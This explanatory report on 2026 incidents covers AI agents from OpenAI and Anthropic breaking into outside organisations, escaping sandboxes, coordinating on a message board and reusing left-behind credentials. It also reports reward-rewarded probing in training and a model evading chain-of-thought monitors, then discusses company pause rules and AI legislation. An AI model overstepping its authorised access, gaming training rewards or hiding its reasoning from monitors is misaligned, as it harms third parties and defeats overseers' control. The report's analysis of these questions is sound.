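On 17 July, after reading Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data were safe. Two days later, OpenAI began an internal investigation after an alert about unusual activity on its systems. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials.

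### The other cases, and how long each stayed hidden

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and broken into the systems of three organisations. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and reports that all three mistakenly assumed they were still in a simulation. The earliest incident occurred in April.

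The search covered more than 141,000 test runs, according to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked into three organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026). Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion, according to the headline of *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026). Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, Anadolu Agency reported.

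On 18 June, an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September.

OpenAI had another incident on 20 September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other work with its most capable models.

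| Case | Event | Discovery | Disclosure | Event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message board among OpenAI's agents | 12 May | about 26 May | 5 August, at a security conference | 85 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face: the victim's timeline | from 11 July | by 13 July | 16 July | 5 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face: OpenAI's timeline | from 11 July | 20 July | 21 July | 10 days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's three incidents | April | 23 to 24 July | 30 July (organisations told on 27 July) | 91 to 120 days |
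| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | by 10 September | 10 September, to the government | 84 days |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | by 25 September | by 25 September | at most 5 days |

The range for Anthropic runs from April 30 back to April 1. Delays were shortest for a victim with good monitoring and for a company that was already on alert. The longest include Anthropic's, which ended only because another company's disclosure prompted a search. The table can't include incidents that no one has looked for yet, so typical delays may be longer than these.

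### Why the same delay costs more when agents are faster

The number of actions an agent can take before anyone intervenes is its speed multiplied by the delay. At one action a minute, an agent running without a break would take about 121,000 actions in 84 days. If its speed doubles, people must intervene in half the time to keep that number the same.

Harm can grow faster than the number of actions, because each success makes the next one easier. At Hugging Face, the agents went from a foothold on one worker to control over several clusters in less than 13 hours. OpenAI found out roughly nine days after the attack began. If the coordinating agents had not stopped early on 12 July, only Hugging Face's own defences would have limited what they did before then.

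Delay also leaves behind tools that other agents can use, so ending the original runs does not remove the danger. On 19 July, after those runs had ended, agents running on a different internal model used keys and code that the earlier agents had left on an OpenAI server to regain administrator access to it.

Some delays don't depend on the agent's speed. If a break-in exposes a medical record, the patient is worse off whether the agent needed a second or a day. Early notice still helps, because the people affected can't change passwords or watch for fraud until someone tells them.

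### What 10 runs in 122 can tell us

Controlled tests can give a better estimate of how often AI agents overstep their limits than incidents discovered by accident. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, with safeguards switched off.

That is 8.2 per cent of runs, but with so few runs the standard 95 per cent interval is wide, from about 4.5 to 14 per cent. The 19 actions are also not independent, because an agent that has overstepped once may be more likely to do it again in the same run. The count also doesn't distinguish trivial breaches from serious ones.

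The result shows that unsanctioned actions were not a fluke under those conditions, but it does not give their rate in ordinary use, where the tasks are different and safeguards are on. OpenAI's follow-up experiments suggest that the rate could be much lower with safeguards. When its models ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products, their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Those experiments were preliminary, and the company has an interest in the outcome.

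If the same hundredfold reduction applied to the British figure, the rate would fall to about one run in 1,200, or about 820 runs with an unsanctioned action in every million. The true rate could be far lower, because most everyday jobs give an agent no reason to exceed its limits. It could also be higher than tests suggest if models behave better when they recognise a test.

### A warning, a security failure or an artefact of testing?

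Amodei and Christiano see the incidents as a warning of worse to come. One of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack agrees. Writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, the investigator called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last such warning.

The best evidence for this view comes from OpenAI's training records. The company reviewed them and found that the research model had probed its surroundings more as one of its training runs went on, and that its unauthorised communication with other agents had become more serious. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour because it produced correct answers. This is close to what one would expect from Christiano's argument about models that learn to cheat for high scores. It also suggests that more training of the same kind, on more capable models, could make the problem worse unless developers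 find and remove the rewards for such behaviour.

IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) puts more weight on gaps in monitoring and governance, and plenty of evidence supports that view. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one set of credentials, staff let a suspicious test continue, and the company restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over a server. Anthropic blamed a "configuration error" for giving its models access to the open internet, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026). A company can fix faults like these without slowing AI development.

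But better configuration would not have been enough at OpenAI. Its agents found previously unknown flaws, and after the company repaired the server and restarted the tests, the agents found another way out within hours. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security had. Anthropic's cases fit the security explanation better, since its models apparently mistook real systems for simulated ones. A safer design would still have to account for that mistake.

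Others blame the tests. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, given many of them impossible tasks, let some work for days and chosen a model trained not to give up. The company calls the result an "outlier scenario". In its data, agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. None of this suggests hostility towards people, and Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

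The behaviour began with ordinary work, which weakens this explanation. In May an agent tried to break out of its environment because it could not open the files it needed to complete a spreadsheet. The first message on the board came from an agent looking for a missing protein database. Another agent gave itself full control of a machine to set the time on a social media post. Customers will also give agents impossible tasks, usually without knowing it.

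It takes all three explanations to account for the Hugging Face case. Training made the agents inclined to look for forbidden routes, the impossible tasks gave them a reason to do so, and weak security let them succeed. The first explanation supports the warning most strongly, because better tests and better networks would not remove the inclination. The warning is weaker as a prediction of catastrophe, because the agents were trying to pass a test, seldom planned beyond the next obstacle, and in a few cases accepted limits that nobody was enforcing.

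### Did anyone lose control?

AI development is plainly outrunning human control, at least in the mildest sense. OpenAI's agents acted against their instructions, and the company neither foresaw the attack nor knew it was under way. Anthropic's models also went where no one had authorised them to go, apparently without realising it.

None of the cases meets Bengio and colleagues' strict definition of loss of control, which requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs within hours of the alert on 19 July. By 23 July it had reported that the whole family of research models was shut down, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version. Some of the agents that Hugging Face locked out simply posted on the message board that their access no longer worked, or decided to wait.

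The attack is relevant to the three conditions for a strict loss of control. The agents were able to evade safeguards and carry out a long plan together, and they showed a tendency to do so in pursuit of a goal. They gained access through their own break-ins as well as from their developer. The record contains no sustained attempt by the agents to keep running against the will of people trying to stop them, because most of the time nobody was trying to stop them.

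The cases also bear on the political meaning of outrunning control, in which a society cannot set or apply its rules in time. Schneier asks why OpenAI does not face charges under American computer crime law, and supposes that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. In the Medicare case, the Australian government could not act for 84 days because nobody had told it about the intrusion.

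## Company rules for when to stop

After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for itself what to switch off and when to switch it back on. Both already had a safety framework, which is a company's published rules on which safeguards a model's capabilities require before the company trains, uses or releases it. The companies aim to decide how much danger is too much before they have built a model that dangerous, because it is harder to be impartial once a finished product is waiting for release.

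### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has five steps:

1. OpenAI names the dangerous capabilities. It tracks three: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each must offer a plausible route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
2. It sets thresholds. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, while one at the Critical level brings a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, one way to reach Critical is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help.
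3. It tests the model, first automatically and then, if it needs more evidence, with experts. Testers use a version that hardly ever refuses a request. OpenAI treats the result as a minimum, since outsiders may later get more out of the model.
4. It requires safeguards. A High model needs them before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, because it could do damage from inside the company.
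5. If the safeguards fall short, OpenAI holds the model back. A group of its own leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which top management can reject. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must publicly acknowledge the change, stay more protective than the other developer and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

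Step four was unfinished for the Critical level. OpenAI had not yet specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, so the framework required it to "halt further development" until it had. OpenAI expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level.

### GPT-6 Astra, from first suspicion to release

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra, which it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all work in which Astra acted as an agent.

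Over the next three weeks OpenAI gathered more evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two flaws nobody had known about. When experts set it to work on a well-protected browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

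On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026) and declared the safeguards good enough for release. When tested with attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI also gave both models the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face attack, and planted forbidden targets nearby. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went after them in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none.

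The public release began two days later, without the most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI first gave those to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that false alarms from the safeguards may interrupt ordinary users' legitimate tasks, even those unrelated to cybersecurity.

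One of OpenAI's safeguards had become weaker. Its monitors rely partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that Astra did this under instruction and breaks restrictions less often than Sol overall, but a good record under monitoring is weaker evidence when a model is better at hiding its reasoning.

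### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

The framework influenced what OpenAI did. It specified what to test for, and the result delayed a valuable product. But it required OpenAI to halt development, and OpenAI halted only part of it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the plan as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence. "Cannot rule out" is weaker than a finding that a model is Critical, and by the time the company made that finding it had described the safeguards it considered necessary. But it worked these out after it already had the model, then judged its own work sufficient. The update it had expected to make beforehand was also not ready. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewriting was still under way. The framework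 did not require anyone outside OpenAI to agree that Astra was safe enough.

### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic once pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published safety plans and risk reports.

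Semafor reported that the reason was to avoid slowing development. If a careful company stops while an equally capable rival carries on, the danger remains and the careful company loses its influence. In November, Amodei made a more general version of this argument, called "Race to the Top". He says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He thinks this works best if Anthropic is in the lead, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

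Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". The new condition leaves little of the old pledge, because Anthropic no longer promises to stop when companies are nearly level, which is when they are under the most pressure to cut corners. Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. thezvi sees no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice in time, or to act on it if he did. The promise has no threshold or test, so an outsider could not tell whether Anthropic had broken it.

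A company can have good reason to change its framework, since it learns which of its rules are useless. One test of a change is whether the new version would demand more or less of the company in the same situation. By that standard, Anthropic loosened its rules in February, while OpenAI tightened some of its rules in August. OpenAI previously monitored only the training and internal use that it considered riskiest. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol.

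Both companies also keep a separate document for legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union, and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. thezvi complains that Anthropic likewise wrote one framework for California and another "for real". A company can usually withdraw, on its own, any promise that goes beyond its legal duties.

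### What the companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the company's summer measures. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September.

| Company and date | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | The attack on Hugging Face | Research runs of frontier models that could execute code or reach the internet | A limited form of code execution, after a short break | Differed by project |
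| OpenAI, announced 18 August | The same attack, and early evidence about Astra | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release; its largest planned run | Afterwards, smaller-scale training and tests | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August |
| OpenAI, 7 August | Astra's possible Critical level | Work with Astra that did not meet new security rules | Work with Astra that met them | Until each project complied |
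| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Came after break-ins during its own tests | External cyber tests and higher-risk training environments | Other training | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, 20 September | An agent in training reached the internet | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Work with less capable models; attempts to break its own defences | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | The public release planned for October | Not reported | Open-ended |
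| Anthropic, November | No incident; more time for security and alignment | Pre-training of its next frontier model | Work outside that training run | At least six weeks, to January or later |

According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had also delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

OpenAI's September training pause lasted 11 days by the company's account, but outsiders could easily have thought it lasted a month. The company announced the pause by 25 September and, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), did not disclose until 23 October that training had resumed. OpenAI's statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, dates the restart to 1 October, which means the pause began on 20 September, the day of the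 incident.

OpenAI used part of that time to let teams of agents attack its research environments. The agents escaped from their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found. It says it discovered no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which is a fairly modest assurance. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research published a pilot review from earlier in the year, in which they had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

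### Who decides when to stop

The holds are good evidence that frontier companies can pause. OpenAI interrupted work on its most valuable models several times in three months, and Anthropic postponed a major training run even though no accident had forced it to.

They are much weaker evidence that the companies' rules work. Only the Astra hold clearly began with a capability threshold, the basis of OpenAI's framework. Most of the others began with an agent's misconduct or a security weakness. OpenAI seems to have noticed the problem, since it said in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

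OpenAI also responded very differently to similar events. In May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission, and testing continued. In September a single agent did so, and the company stopped nearly all work with its best models. To its credit, it had probably learned from Hugging Face, but no published rule determined its response in either month. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its own training. It has since built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Fortune (2026).

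The companies also decided when to restart. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's commitments as a former nonprofit, lists how quickly staff resumed training and testing among the decisions the company must answer for. It points out that state attorneys general obtained commitments on such decisions when OpenAI restructured, and that the nonprofit that still controls this area is responsible for them. So OpenAI isn't entirely free to judge itself, although this check comes after the decision.

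### How much does a six-week delay slow things down?

With a doubling time of four months, six weeks is roughly a third of a doubling. If all progress stopped for six weeks, a company whose best model could do 12-hour tasks would still have a 12-hour model at the end of the delay, instead of one that could do tasks of about 15 hours.

This overstates the effect, because Anthropic postponed only one stage of building one model. In the meantime its researchers can run smaller experiments and improve their data and training methods, and the chips reserved for the large run can do other work. When pre-training begins, the model benefits from all of this. It may arrive later than planned but be better than the version Anthropic would have started in November. A rough correction is

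progress lost = (1 − share that continues) × 42/122 of a doubling

If half of the usual progress continues during the delay, the company loses about a sixth of a doubling and reaches about 13.5 hours instead of 15. The true share of progress that would continue is unknown. The loss could also be larger than the formula suggests if the delayed model would itself have sped up research, or if the delay runs past January. The four-month doubling time describes the best models from all developers, so one company's delay might not change it if others carry on.

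Permanent safeguards may slow a company more than a short pause does. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, those models can do about a sixth less work, which over a year is as much as a two-month pause would lose.

The effect of a delay depends on how people use the time. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety-related projects, and has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. If 100 people spend the six-week delay on these projects, they will put in about 12 working years. That is a serious effort, but the number of fixed problems doesn't show how many dangerous ones remain. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's statement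 that the delay was proactive and not prompted by a security incident. Anthropic will delay training further if it has not met its standards by January, although it sets those standards itself.

### Is caution good for business?

Some people suspect that the companies' caution is partly marketing. When a company warns that a model is too dangerous for general use, it also advertises how capable the model is, and restricting access lets it choose its customers. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocks the head of a leading AI company for worrying about the speed of AI as if nobody could do anything about it.

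The companies reply that caution costs them money. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says the September pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. thezvi, who follows Anthropic closely, thinks it sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment, but not always.

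The Astra designation fits either account, since OpenAI announced a frightening capability and had a product on sale within days. The September events are harder to explain as marketing. OpenAI had to admit that an agent had got out again, two months after the Hugging Face incident. It also gave up an October launch because GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, weeks after calling GPT-6 Astra its "most aligned model to date".

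A company can be sincerely cautious and also have good commercial reasons for caution. OpenAI has a strong reason to prevent another attack like the one in July, because it would lose customers and make regulation more likely. That motive is weaker when most of the harm would fall on other people or would be hard to trace to the company. In a passage thezvi quotes, Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

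## How fast laws are made and applied

Companies cannot rewrite laws the way they can rewrite their own safety frameworks, but laws take far longer to make. The European Union's AI Act is a useful example because it covers frontier models and has gone through every stage from proposal to enforcement.

### The EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal mostly regulated AI by its use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring, and set heavy requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications. General-purpose models don't fit this scheme, because the same model can sort job applications or write a birthday poem. Lawmakers therefore added separate duties for the developers of these models during the negotiations.

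The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those developers; labels on deepfakes |
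| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent |
| 2 December 2027, originally 2 August 2026 | High-risk duties for uses such as recruitment, credit and policing |
| 2 August 2028, originally 2 August 2027 | High-risk duties for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts |

The rules on general-purpose models took about 63 months to go from proposal to enforcement. Lawmaking took 39 months, and the other 24 were waiting periods written into the Act. In the second year of waiting, developers already had duties, but the Commission could not yet fine them. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes supervision in that period as very cooperative. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can now evaluate these models, restrict their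 access to the European market and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties for other reasons. According to its preamble, the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities and procedures for checking compliance. Lawmakers thought that keeping the original date could raise companies' costs too much.

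The postponement also gives companies another 12 or 16 months to release high-risk systems that may never have to comply. A system already on sale when the duties begin is generally exempt until its maker significantly changes the design.

### No penalty so far

The Commission's AI Office sent developers of general-purpose models its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received one, but gives the date as 1 September. In October the office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins, because the Commission considered the information they had volunteered insufficient. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported then that the Commission had found no breach of the Act and imposed no sanction. No fine had become public by early December,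 though the power to impose one was only four months old.

It is unclear whether the Act covers the attack on Hugging Face. Some legal experts say that it exempts models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules do not apply during tests, but says they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, and this may complicate the argument. The Commission gained its enforcement powers three weeks after the attack. Having them earlier would not have settled whether the Act applied, because it mainly governs AI that companies sell or put into use, and this attack began in a company's own test.

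### How many doublings fit into a law

Dividing the length of a delay by the doubling time of METR's time horizons gives a rough idea of how much AI changes while a law is on its way:

doublings = months of delay / months per doubling

growth in time horizon = 2^doublings

| Period | Months | At seven months per doubling | At four months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, from proposal to enforcement for general-purpose models | 63 | 9 doublings, 512-fold | not applicable |
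| A law that takes two years | 24 | 3.4 doublings, 11-fold | 6 doublings, 64-fold |
| Postponement of high-risk duties for uses such as recruitment | 16 | 2.3 doublings, 5-fold | 4 doublings, 16-fold |
| Digital Omnibus, from proposal to force | 8 | 1.1 doublings, 2-fold | 2 doublings, 4-fold |

The four-month doubling time describes recent models, so it does not suit a period that began in 2021. But nine doublings is probably too low an estimate for the AI Act, because the measured horizon doubled nearly eight times in just the 35 months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

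A time horizon 512 times as long does not make AI 512 times as dangerous. Some harms hardly depend on the time horizon. An app that makes fake nude pictures, for example, needs a good image model, not the ability to work for 12 hours. Other dangers may change little until a model can finish a whole break-in on its own, then rise suddenly and level off. Defences can also improve in the meantime.

A law does not necessarily go out of date as horizons grow. A ban on fake nude pictures applies just as well to next year's models, though a list of required tests may miss those models' most dangerous abilities. The calculation is mainly a reason for lawmakers not to base a law on the details of present models.

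### Faster routes are narrower or softer

The EU can legislate much faster than it did with the AI Act. The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and its *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) announced a political agreement on 7 May. The regulation came into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

Lawmakers used the Omnibus to ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the regulation. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a system breaks the ban only if its maker intended it to produce such images, or failed to install adequate safeguards when they were a foreseeable and reproducible result.

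The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the ban's first day the Commission used a separate law on online platforms to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping such apps off their services. The Commission had published only draft guidelines on how the ban applies, with comments open until 8 January 2027. Companies therefore have to obey the ban before they know exactly how officials will interpret it.

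China has also acted quickly on a narrow subject. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules on AI services that imitate human personalities, and the rules took effect on 15 July 2026. As that date approached, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom humanlike agents. Companies changed their products less than seven months after the draft, though this does not show whether users are better off.

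American states have been faster than Congress. California's governor signed a transparency law for frontier developers in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. Illinois passed its own in early 2026, and New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News. These laws passed quickly partly because they mainly require disclosure, which is easier to agree on than a power to stop a model's release.

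The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came even faster, ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although NDTV Profit quotes Trump as calling it "morally binding". Companies that would have hired an auditor anyway lose little by signing, and any signatory can leave if it later finds the auditor inconvenient.

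### The American dispute over state laws

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI safety law by early December 2026. Much of the federal debate has been about preemption, where federal law overrides state law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

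The House bill closest to a national standard is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. It would require audits and transparency reports only from developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The original text would also stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would instead make the federal rules a minimum and allow stricter state laws.

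*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her new version would also require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which improves the chances of a floor. But unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. The same applies to a Senate bill from September that, according to Mills, would create an AI Safety Board with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

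Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, wants a consistent national standard. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he points to laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. He says conflicting rules are especially costly for small businesses. That argument is good for consumer services but weaker for frontier safety, because few small businesses train models above the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The CCIA also estimates, using its own assumptions, that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption.

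Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wants states to keep their say over fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. He objects to proposals for a three-year freeze on state AI laws, such as the House draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he says. At the four-month doubling rate, three years would be nine doublings. thezvi quotes Amodei as also wanting federal law to set mainly a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas.

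A federal minimum standard would not end the dispute, because someone would still have to decide whether a state law that demands different tests is more protective, and companies could challenge each decision in court.

### Why laws are late

People who complain about slow laws often mean several different problems, and quicker procedures would solve only some of them.

| Cause of delay | Example | Would a quicker procedure help? |
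|---|---|---|
| Deliberation | The 39 months it took to make the AI Act | Yes, but with less scrutiny |
| Missing information | The 2021 proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models | No |
| Too few experts | Late standards and national authorities in the EU | Only with more staff |
| Lobbying | An attempt to exempt German industry from rules in the AI Act | Hardly |
| Disagreement about ends | The White House's opposition to Utah's AI bill | No |

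The shortage of experts continues after a law passes. The Omnibus calls on the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) warns that enforcement also depends on national governments designating and funding their authorities. The office can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, but the panel first met only shortly before enforcement began. The office has up to four months to tell national authorities whether it will act on a request about an AI system it supervises.

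In the EU, lobbying seems to have changed the rules more than it delayed them. According to Greens/EFA's *AI trilogue* (2026), the final talks on the Omnibus slipped by about a week because Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, tried to exempt German industry. Greens/EFA is a party group that opposed him. Machinery did end up under separate, sector-specific rules, which will affect its makers for much longer than the delay.

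Slow procedure did not hold up Utah's bill. Fiefia's proposal, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days, passed a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House then wrote to a leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in that chamber. Someone who thinks the bill was a mistake would not call its failure a delay.

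Of the five causes, therefore, only deliberation is mainly a matter of speed. Governments can spend money to reduce the shortage of experts, and better monitoring can supply some of the missing information. Faster procedures cannot settle a disagreement about whether a law should exist, though they can help whoever holds power at the time to win it.

### The case for slow laws

Opponents of new AI laws point out that companies are already liable for many harms. Under American tort law, people can generally claim compensation from a company that harmed them by failing to take reasonable care. Liability works fairly well in a case like the attack on Hugging Face, because the victim knows who was responsible and can add up the repair costs. It works less well when nobody can trace the harm, or when the damages would exceed everything the company owns. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable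 even if they comply with AI laws, but does not think liability alone can make AI safe.

Criminal law has a different gap. The law against hacking is long established, but lawmakers assumed that a person would do the hacking. The main American computer crime statute generally applies to people who intentionally enter a system without permission. A prosecutor would find that intent hard to prove against a company that did not know what its AI agents were doing.

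There is also good evidence that early rules can be bad. The AI Act required every company that provided or used AI to ensure that its staff understood the technology well enough. Lawmakers later found that this requirement did not suit all companies and especially burdened small ones. The Omnibus therefore requires companies only to take measures that help their staff learn about AI.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits that xAI and the Justice Department brought against it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complains that the replacement removes important safety and testing requirements. The state may have acted too early, or it may have given way to pressure.

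The history of the AI Act also supports slow lawmaking, though partly by luck. If the EU had finished the Act in 18 months, before ChatGPT appeared, the rules for general-purpose models would probably have been missing or much weaker. Lawmakers could have added them later, but only if a majority had backed the amendment.

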